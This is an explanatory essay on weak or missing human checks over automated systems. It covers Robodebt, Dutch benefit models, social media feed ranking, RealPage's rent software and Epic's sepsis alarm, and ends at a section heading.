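The agency had used averaging before 2015, but officers also examined the file, contacted the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers before deciding that someone owed money, according to the Commission's text as reposted by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, the tax data became the primary evidence, and the agency could act on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. The agency gave people a gross income figure for a period that might not match the time they had worked. If they did not supply details to contradict it, the system automatically raised a debt. To disprove a debt, people had to find old payslips and bank statements, Schneider writes.

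An officer's inquiry could have caught many of these errors. In the invented example, one reply from the employer would have shown that the job ended halfway through the year. The woman could also have shown this, but only if she received the letter, understood what was wrong with the figure and still had her records. The scheme shifted this checking to individuals who, unlike officials, could not compel an employer to answer.

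Before Robodebt, the agency had no proof of a debt if an officer could not establish what someone had earned, but under the scheme the lack of a reply was enough to create one. Dutch parents were in much the same position when a document went missing.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, estimated that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. The New Daily's *'Gross betrayal'* (2023) gave similar figures when the Commission published its findings, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Some of these people may have owed something, but averaging could not show which of them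 did or how much.

The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. In November 2019, it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised in June 2020. The government settled a class action that year and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024).

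The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it called for a clear route to review, publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a body with the power to audit the systems. It also recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. The debt could then be reviewed before the person loses any money.

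These recommendations apply to simple arithmetic as much as to advanced AI. The EU AI Act covers public benefits, but its definition of AI might exclude a program like Robodebt.

### A weak check compared with a missing one

The Dutch model had a nominal human check, while Robodebt removed the one it inherited. The Dutch check still limited the number of cases, because officials had time to review only about a hundred of the selected applications a month. Robodebt had no comparable limit and affected 433,000 people over five years, an average of more than 7,000 a month. But the Dutch demands were often far larger, easily reaching tens of thousands of euros, so each case could do much more damage.

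The two failures also needed different fixes. Restoring the officers' inquiries would probably have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts, because the evidence existed and was easy to interpret. Hiring more reviewers in the Netherlands could have made matters worse, because they would have found more missing signatures and the all-or-nothing policy would have required them to reclaim more full years of benefit, even when that was disproportionate.

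Appeals did little to make up for these failures. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee found that the Dutch tax authority handled objections slowly, and not independently of the official who had made the first decision. In Australia, the Royal Commission recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions. Without such a system, a person can win an appeal while the agency keeps applying the same method to everyone else.

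### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

The city of Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project. The city left nationality out of the model, tested it for bias and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. An early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also hardly better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

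Amsterdam's tests on past cases had not predicted how its model would treat new applicants. The city discovered this before relying on the model because it compared wrong flags across groups during a limited trial. The national tax authority had regularly evaluated its own model's technical performance and the money it brought in. But the Ministry of Finance admitted that staff did not properly examine what kinds of people the model tended to select until late 2019, more than six years after they began using it.

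## Social media feeds, harm to young users and violence in Myanmar

Officials in the Dutch tax office opened each file that the risk model selected, but no one checks the ranking of a social media feed before the app displays it. The program that ranks the posts is a recommender that makes no plans, so a scale based on autonomy would put it near the bottom. Yet a British coroner, two American juries and a UN investigation have connected social media with serious harm. It is harder to establish how much of that harm came from the ranking.

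### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. The program picked about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts. Roughly half of the candidates came from accounts the user followed. A neural network then estimated the probability that the user would like, reply to, report or otherwise respond to each candidate. The program multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369.

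Suppose the candidates include a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's insulting remark about politics. With invented probabilities, the scores would be:

| Reaction | Weight | Photo | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 3% |
| Score | | 0.185 | 0.425 |

The insult ranks higher than the photo, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If there is also a 0.1% chance that the user will report the insult, its score falls by 0.369, to 0.056, and the photo ranks higher. The weight on reports is therefore an automatic check, but only on posts the user objects to, and a depressed teenager who saves posts about self-harm is unlikely to report them.

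After scoring, the program removed posts from blocked accounts, avoided long runs of posts by one author, mixed in adverts and displayed the result. The user's next actions became data for later predictions. Twitter said it ran this process about five billion times a day, in under 1.5 seconds on average, so staff could not have reviewed the individual rankings. X has since changed its system.

Meta's feeds on Facebook and Instagram work on similar principles. Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI safety is not a model property*, explained them as an expert witness in New Mexico's case against the company. His testimony appears in the state's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Developers set the goals, and the algorithms use large amounts of data to predict what each user is most likely to engage with from moment to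 moment. Narayanan testified that Meta could choose other goals. For example, it could ask users more often what they value, or measure value over long periods instead of in very short experiments.

Most platform checks examine single posts. Filters and moderators remove posts that break the rules, often after someone complains. Users can scroll past a post, but they can't see what the program left out or why it chose what it did, and even a pause can count as interest. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that checks on single items miss harm that builds up over weeks. When an algorithm steers a teenager into self-harm content, the paper says, "the harm is in the accumulation" rather than in any single recommendation.

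### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. According to Malay Mail (2023), the inquest heard that she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram in the six months before her death. Of these, 2,100 (13%) related to depression, self-harm or suicide, about a dozen a day. The figures cover only posts she responded to, so they do not show how many she saw or how many an algorithm had chosen for her.

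On 30 September 2022, the senior coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while "suffering from depression and the negative effects of on-line content". Two weeks later, he wrote in his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she had not requested. He thought the material had likely contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

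This official finding concerns one death and is far from establishing that ranking was the main cause. Walker also listed the lack of age checks and separate platforms for children, and the fact that parents could not see what she was viewing. A coroner in England cannot decide whether a company is legally liable. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022) lists replies to his report from Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter, but her father said that Meta had shown no "significant change in direction".

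Some of the posts were graphic, and a better filter could have removed them. Others would have been hard to fault on their own. At the inquest, a Meta executive said many of the posts were safe ways for people to express themselves, but conceded that some had broken the company's rules.

The functional criterion is hard to apply here because it counts how many wrong outputs get through. Suppose a moderator correctly judges each of 100 sad posts acceptable for a 14-year-old. The error rate is zero, but a feed that shows a depressed child all 100 in one evening could still do harm. For a feed, the output to assess is therefore the sequence of posts a person sees over days or weeks. An effective check would also have to work on that sequence, perhaps by limiting how many sad posts a child sees in a day.

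### What American courts have decided

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, decided in August 2024, a federal appeals court held that this protection did not cover TikTok's own recommendations. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting a dangerous challenge, and her mother alleged that TikTok had recommended a video of it to Nylah. The court reasoned that TikTok was expressing itself when it selected and promoted videos. It suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

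The court assumed the allegations were true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case early, and did not find that the recommendation caused her death. Other federal appeals courts have interpreted Section 230 as giving platforms broader protection.

In Los Angeles, lawyers for a young woman known as K.G.M. avoided much of this dispute by attacking the apps' design. They compared features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications to a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). On 25 March 2026, the jury awarded her $6 million. The award consisted of $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, which Google owns, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

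In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and found that Section 230 did not bar the claims, Mealey's reported. Google told The American Bazaar (2026) that it would appeal, and Meta filed its appeal in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The verdict concerns one person and a combination of features, so it doesn't show what effect the ranking had by itself.

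The New Mexico case produced much more detailed findings. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. On 6 August, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and a significant contributing cause of a youth mental health crisis. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal.

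The evidence on mental health was mixed in quality. New Mexico students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than students who used it less often, but depression may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. An expert for the state used a student survey to try to adjust for other causes. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media, and that these children made up 21% of all those with a concern. The figures imply that nearly half of the state's children in that age group have at least one concern, so the definition must be broad. A 2023 review by the US National Academies found that existing research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the population.

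The evidence about recommending people is stronger because it links a specific output to a specific danger. In 2019, an internal Meta document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who approach children for sexual purposes) were teenagers. In an internal chat the next year, an employee attributed 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors to the feature that suggests people a user may know. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court concluded that recommended connections did the most significant harm in this area. The court left WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, out of its orders because WhatsApp does not recommend people or content.

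Biedscheid prohibited Meta from recommending minors' accounts to adults they are not connected with. This simple, fixed check doesn't rely on anyone noticing a dangerous match. He also limited notifications at night and during school hours, and capped minors' use of Facebook and Instagram at a combined 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

He ordered no changes to content ranking, even though he had found that it could create harmful feedback loops. He called the state's requests about algorithms "vague and aspirational" and thought they would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. Restricting features that the whole industry uses could also have made Meta uncompetitive. In the United States, a court can find that a feed contributes to harm and still be unable to change how it ranks posts.

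Most other cases have ended without a decision. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta agreed on 26 August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Meta also agreed to a daily time limit for children and tighter controls on harmful material. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) gives the maximum payment as $17.1 billion and the number of attorneys general as 52. TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap settled with the two teenage plaintiffs in the weeks before a second Los Angeles trial in November.

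Settlements are not admissions, and the allegations in those cases remain unproven. A law professor told Bansal that the companies have decent defences on causation, because it is hard to show a specific feature harmed a specific person. He thought they were settling winnable cases to avoid the risk of a massive verdict.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative and said senior generals should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

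The mission's 2018 report described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It judged the company's response "slow and ineffective". The report did not measure how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and called for an independent and thorough examination of that question. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further that March, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role".

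Facebook's checks on posts in Myanmar were very weak. A Reuters investigation in August 2018 found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. By June 2018, there were about 60 for some 18 million users. Software could not make up for the shortage. Many people in Myanmar typed in a non-standard font encoding that Facebook's tools had difficulty reading, and Reuters found that its translation feature had turned a call to kill Rohingya into an English sentence about a rainbow. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the company could delete posts but lacked the epistemic access to know which ones to delete.

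Poor moderation explains why hateful posts stayed up, but not how much Facebook's ranking spread them. *The Social Atrocity* (2022), an Amnesty International report that drew on internal documents leaked by a former Facebook employee, concluded that the company's algorithms had "proactively amplified" content against the Rohingya. In one document from 2020, staff found that more than 70% of the views of a video featuring Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches, came from Facebook suggesting it after another video. This is good evidence that recommendations could spread such material widely, but it concerns one video and dates from three years after the massacres.

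Other causes of the violence are easier to document than Facebook's ranking of posts. Members of the military secretly ran popular Facebook pages and used them to spread hatred, and deadly violence against the Rohingya in 2012 came before most people in Myanmar had internet access. Nobody outside Facebook has the data to estimate how much smaller the audience for hatred would have been if posts had appeared in chronological order. It is reasonable to conclude that ranking helped spread incitement, but there is not enough evidence to estimate how much of the violence it caused.

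Facebook accepted part of the criticism in November 2018, when it published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR and admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. By then it had 99 reviewers who spoke Burmese and had banned the military's commander-in-chief. When Amnesty's report appeared, Meta said that it supported efforts to hold the military accountable and that advice from local groups and international institutions guided its safety work in Myanmar.

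### Experiments that change real feeds

Researchers can test the effects of ranking by randomly assigning people to different feeds. Meta and outside academics ran the best-known early experiments of this kind on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced ranked feeds with posts in chronological order, and Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of posts people saw from like-minded sources.

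Later teams used browser extensions, which can rearrange a feed without the platform's help. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used one on X to show people fewer or more posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some moved up posts that might appeal across party lines, and one added reliable news. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) instead assigned users to one of X's two feeds, ranked or chronological.

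| Experiment | Sample | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users | Three months | Less time on the platforms, but no significant change in polarisation |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 23,000 Facebook users | Three months | A third less like-minded content, but no measurable effect on eight attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users | Ten days | Feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale |
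| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users | About seven weeks | Switching to the ranked feed made some political priorities more conservative |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms | Six months | The gap in feelings between the user's own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees |

The Gauthier experiment helps to explain why the Meta studies found so little. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime. People who moved the other way hardly changed. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, says this is because they kept following accounts they had begun to follow while the algorithm was on. The ranked feed showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, according to Nature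 Asia.

Guess and colleagues tested only the switch away from ranking, on people who had often used ranked feeds for years, so their result shows that three months without ranking did not undo whatever effect ranking had already had. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the study that reduced like-minded posts, since recommendations may have shaped which accounts a person follows. Facebook also introduced emergency measures around the 2020 election that temporarily cut the amount of untrustworthy news in its normal ranked feed, which made the comparison group less typical.

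Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand scattered users may also underestimate the effect of changing the ranking for everybody. A ranking that rewards anger may lead politicians and publishers to write angrier posts, and everyone in the experiment sees those posts, whichever group they are in. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that changing a feed algorithm also alters how people interact with one another, which such experiments can't capture.

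Even so, the effects researchers have found are modest. Stray and colleagues reduced their index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The 1.5-degree change, however, is equivalent to reversing two and a half years of the long-term American trend, which has added about 0.6 degrees a year. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in which party people supported.

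A company could apparently adopt a less divisive ranking without losing much of its audience. Under the alternative rankings, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, though Stray and colleagues could only change feeds on desktop computers.

These experiments studied adults in the United States, mostly measured political attitudes, and reported averages, so none of them tested what happened to Molly Russell or the Rohingya. Suppose a feed seriously harms one user in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. A sample the size of Stray and colleagues' would contain about one such person, and no average would reveal the harm. On a platform with 100 million users, the same feed would seriously harm 10,000 people. Small average effects are therefore good evidence that feeds don't transform most people's politics, but weak evidence about rare and severe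 harm.

### The Digital Services Act as a tier based on reach

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places platforms in its top tier based on how many people use them. A platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, counts as "very large" once the European Commission designates it. Whether the platform ranks content with a simple formula or a highly capable model does not affect its tier.

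Very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and people's mental well-being. The assessment must consider how the platform's recommenders contribute to each risk. Platforms must also take reasonable measures to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

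The law thus assigns services to a tier by their reach and gives that tier duties concerning checks. Because the assessment covers the whole service, it can address harm that builds up over many individually acceptable posts. However, the company does the first assessment itself, and the law sets no minimum amount of harm that the company's measures must prevent.

Enforcement has begun to affect how feeds work. In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw its EU scheme that gave users points for watching videos. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to stop switching them back to the profiled one. In December, the European Commission fined X €120 million over its verification badges, advertising records and restrictions on researchers, not its ranking.

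The most direct challenge to feed design came on 6 February 2026, when the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm children and vulnerable adults. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and suggested that the company might have to change its recommender. TikTok rejected the preliminary findings, which are closer to formal accusations than to a judgment. They concern the kind of design change that Biedscheid felt unable to order.

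In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but the final Act left them out. One argument for the omission is that the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to manage the risks, and a recital in the AI Act refers to that overlap. The high-risk tier also requires human oversight. Because these systems make billions of rankings a day, people could only oversee them by watching overall patterns, such as how much self-harm content reaches children, and having the power to change the weights.

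A threshold based on reach also depends on which population it is measured against. The EU set its threshold at 45 million users, a tenth of its population. Facebook's 18 million users in Myanmar were far fewer than that but made up about a third of the country. If Myanmar had set its own threshold at a tenth of its population, Facebook would have had more than three times that many users. A platform could likewise reach nearly every teenager in a small EU member state and still be well below the EU threshold.

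## Rent recommendations and the automatic acceptance of prices

American landlords could reject any rent that RealPage's software proposed, whereas nobody approves a social media ranking before it appears. RealPage is a Texas company that sells pricing software to apartment building owners and managers. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued it, alleging that the software helped competing landlords keep rents high. The fullest account is the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), a notice that reprints the amended complaint with a proposed settlement. The complaint quotes RealPage's internal documents and testimony from landlords, but no court has tested its allegations.

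### From signed leases to a daily rent

The complaint focuses on two programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, which landlords used for about 3 million apartments. These landlords agreed to share lease details with RealPage every night, including the rent after discounts, the length of the lease and the number of people who had visited or applied. RealPage's other products gave it confidential data on more than 16 million apartments, and its staff made over 50,000 calls a month to landlords to collect more. The rents a rival's tenants agreed to pay and the dates their leases end are normally private, unlike advertised rents, which anyone can look up.

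AI Revenue Management used this data in three stages. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained its models of supply and demand on millions of leases and applications, and it applied the results to clients across the country. Each night, the software recommended a rent for every floor plan in a building, such as its one-bedroom apartments. It compared actual leasing with its forecast, checked whether rents in similar buildings nearby had changed, and estimated how many tenants the landlord would gain or lose at each price. After the landlord set the floor plan's rent, the software calculated a price for each apartment, adjusting for features such as a good view and for the lease's end date.

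Several rules favoured higher rents. The software could recommend a rent above the range it had calculated for the local market, but not below it. It could add a premium to a lease ending when many other apartments were likely to be empty, but it gave no discount to one ending when few would be. If rivals' rents rose, it recommended an increase even when the building was already letting apartments at the expected rate. One landlord's increase could therefore lead to higher recommendations for its neighbours, whose increases could then affect the first landlord's next recommendation.

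### How a recommendation became a rent

RealPage asked each building's manager to review the recommendations by 9:30 every morning. The manager could accept a rent, keep the previous day's or enter a different one. Accepting was quick because the manager could approve many recommendations at once. To refuse, the manager had to deal with each floor plan separately and give "specific business commentary". This had to cite something the model could not take into account, such as building work, and not just a preference for another price.

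A RealPage pricing adviser then read the explanation. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the regional manager, who was usually the building manager's boss. Some landlords used their own pricing staff instead, but RealPage required those staff to take its course and pass an exam. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may stop overriding if they must report every override, and their warning fits this arrangement well.

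RealPage described its advisers as part of a system of "checks and balances", but they gave extra scrutiny when a building manager rejected the software's rent. When the manager accepted it, the adviser put the rent into effect, usually within an hour. A second opinion can still be useful, since a manager may cut a rent in a panic after one slow week.

Landlords could also skip the morning review by using automatic acceptance, which approved any recommendation within set limits. The default limits were a change of 3% in a day and 8% in a week. A rent of $2,000 could rise by $60 in a day and $160 in a week without anyone looking at it. A further option, called partial acceptance, applied recommendations that exceeded the limit, but only up to the limit. If the daily limit was 4% and the software recommended 5%, the rent rose by 4%.

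Like a spending limit that allows many small payments, these limits do little against gradual errors. The default limited only the speed of increases, so four weekly increases of 8%, each within the default, would take the $2,000 rent to about $2,720. The complaint does not allege that rents typically rose this fast, and the software's own estimate of demand would usually have prevented this.

Landlords could change the limits or turn the feature off. RealPage's guidance told staff to confirm that it was on when a new client joined, and its training material described building enough trust that clients would eventually "accept all recommendations". If a landlord was reluctant, advisers were to suggest turning the feature on with limits of 0%, so that it approved nothing. The adviser then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. In January 2018, the landlord Willow Bridge asked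 its competitor Greystar how it used automatic acceptance, and Greystar's pricing director sent the company's standard limits.

### What the acceptance figures show

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan was within 1% of it. The Department of Justice also gives figures for wider margins:

| Final rent compared with the recommendation | Range if the recommendation is $2,000 | Share of final rents |
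|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | $1,980 to $2,020 | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | $1,950 to $2,050 | Nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | $1,900 to $2,100 | More than 85% |

The first figure, a national average for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023, implies that landlords departed from the recommendation at least half the time. The third figure suggests that most of those departures were small, so their frequency may overstate how vigorously landlords reviewed the recommendations.

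Neither figure shows whether landlords raised or lowered the recommended rents. At a meeting of YieldStar users in May 2021, one participant said that the model had been too slow for about a third of the communities they managed, and that they were pushing rents above its recommendations. Such overrides make tenants worse off, so a high override rate is weak evidence that anyone is protecting tenants without data on how many overrides lowered the rent.

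The figures may also overstate the software's influence. A competent manager without it might have chosen a rent within 5% of the recommendation anyway, since the manager and the software would be following the same market. But the figures cover only the rents set for floor plans. For landlords who used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, rivals' data affected the prices of individual apartments even if the manager had overridden every floor plan's rent.

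### Estimates of the cost to tenants

The best-known estimate comes from President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the average cost at $70 a month for tenants in buildings that used the software, and the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion, which implies about 4.5 million apartments. The cost varied widely by city. In Atlanta it was $181 a month, according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Atlanta renters* (2024).

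The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) compares the rents that would maximise the joint profits of all landlords using the same program with the rents each would choose independently. It does not compare rents before and after landlords adopted the software. The difference between the joint and independent rents depends on how readily tenants leave. If one landlord raises the rent, tenants can move to a neighbour, but if all the neighbours raise theirs too, fewer tenants will find it worth moving.

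In a standard textbook model, the most profitable rent is *c* / (1 − 1/*e*), where *c* is the cost of letting one more apartment and *e* is the percentage of tenants lost when the rent rises by 1%. Suppose *c* is $1,200 a month and a landlord acting alone loses 5% of its tenants for each 1% increase. Its most profitable rent is then $1,500. If landlords acting together would lose only 4%, their most profitable rent is $1,600, so coordination raises each tenant's rent by $100 a month. If they would lose 4.5%, the increase is only about $43, so a small change in the assumption about tenants can more than halve the estimate.

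This method calculates what coordination would cost if it happened, but does not test whether it did. The economists thought their figure was probably too low because it covers only users of RealPage's software, and other landlords may also charge more when their rivals do. Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024) reported RealPage's complaint that the economists had never contacted the company.

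A statement for RealPage in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025) argued that, contrary to the government's allegations, its software's past use of private data had led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments. Signed rents are typically lower than advertised ones, so a program that uses only advertised rents could recommend rents that are too high. Abbott (2025), in *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements*, worries that such lawsuits will discourage pricing tools that make markets more efficient. But a tool could help landlords fill apartments faster and still keep the average rent too high.

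### What the parties agreed and what no court decided

RealPage and the Department of Justice filed their proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. Its main terms respond closely to the complaint:

| Alleged practice | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| Using rivals' private data to calculate each day's rents | RealPage must stop, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models on rivals' recent leases | The data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
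| Setting default limits for automatic acceptance | Each user must set its own limits |
| Allowing rents above the market range but not below it | Users must be able to let recommendations go as far below the range as above it |
| Making refusals difficult | RealPage may not impede overrides or reward staff for winning acceptances |

Automatic acceptance is therefore still legal. Without a default, each landlord has to choose its own limits, which may lead some to choose narrower ones. But a landlord can still enter 3% and 8%, or much higher figures, and the tenant will see no difference. Landlords may also still keep records of why their staff rejected a price.

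After considering eight public comments, the government continued to support the settlement in the Department of Justice's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). A federal judge approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The proposed terms last seven years, although the government can end them after four. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025). Williams reported in *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage* that the company said it had already made or planned the changes.

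Tenants brought their own case against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. That is less than a tenth of the White House economists' estimate of tenants' losses in 2023 alone, even though the settlements cover seven years of leases. The difference does not show that either figure is wrong, because a settlement also reflects each side's chance of losing. The defendants denied the allegations, and the court had "not decided who is right or wrong", according to the notice to tenants on the official website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group).

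The federal settlement likewise came "without trial or adjudication of any issue of fact or law", according to the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). As a result, no court has decided whether landlords unlawfully agreed to align their prices, or how much the software raised rents. The complaint also describes landlords sharing their rent plans directly, by email and in meetings, which makes it harder to isolate the software's effect.

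Some of these questions could still reach a court. In September 2026, a group of states argued that the federal deal had not ended their claims against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reported that the judge in the District of Columbia's separate case had cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027.

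### A checker who gains from the error

Landlords did object when a recommendation cost them money. In 2023, one complained that the software kept recommending increases at a building with too many empty apartments, while similar buildings were cutting their rents. Landlords lose income when apartments stand empty, so they have good reason to catch a rent that nobody will pay, but no such reason to catch an unfairly high rent that tenants will pay.

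Suppose a landlord has 100 apartments and rents out 95 of them at $2,000 a month, collecting $190,000. The software recommends $2,100, at which the landlord would rent out 93 and collect $195,300. The recommendation is correct for the landlord. If normal competition would have kept the rent at $2,000, it is an error for the 93 tenants who each pay $100 too much, but none of them takes part in the morning review. A manager with full information, plenty of time and complete authority to refuse can still approve the increase.

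Some employees may have had a reason to prefer lower rents. For example, a leasing agent who earns a commission on each new tenant would want apartments to fill quickly. Landlords that bought RealPage's advisory service agreed to change their commissions to support revenue growth and to judge the software by revenue instead of occupancy. If they did so, they weakened one of the few reasons employees had to object to a high rent.

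A tenant's usual protection against a high rent is a cheaper apartment nearby, which the landlord does not control. This protection is weaker if nearby landlords use the same private data to set their rents. In 595 American zip codes with at least 1,000 apartments, five or fewer landlords manage more than half of the apartments, so a tenant there may have few alternatives.

The limits on rivals' data will probably help tenants more than the easier overrides. A landlord who cannot see what rivals' tenants have agreed to pay must worry more about being undercut, and so has more reason to reject a high recommendation. Easier overrides then let the landlord act on that worry. The White House economists made the related argument that high prices can last if overriding the software is burdensome.

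The settlement also provides for an independent monitor, who for three years can inspect RealPage's code and interview its staff. Unlike a landlord, the monitor gains nothing from a high rent. But the monitor's job is to check whether RealPage is obeying the settlement, so a tenant who thinks a particular rent is too high still has nobody to review it.

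## A hospital sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Landlords had little reason to object when RealPage's software set a rent too high, but hospital staff have good reason to catch a mistake about a dangerously ill patient. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, which also supplies electronic health records to more than half of the country's hospitals. When the alarm went off, staff could check it by examining the patient, but it gave them no prompt to do so in the cases it missed.

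Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses.

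### How a score became an alert

Epic released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, after developing it on about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems. The model was a penalised logistic regression. It multiplied values from the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medication, by fixed weights and converted the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Training penalised large weights so that the model relied less on chance patterns in the data.

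The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between five and eight, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose six. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the alert at two emergency departments in Houston as a pop-up that interrupted the doctor or nurse. It appeared only when somebody opened the patient's record. The model ordered no tests and gave no drugs, so it would be near the bottom of any scale of autonomy.

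### What the Michigan researchers found

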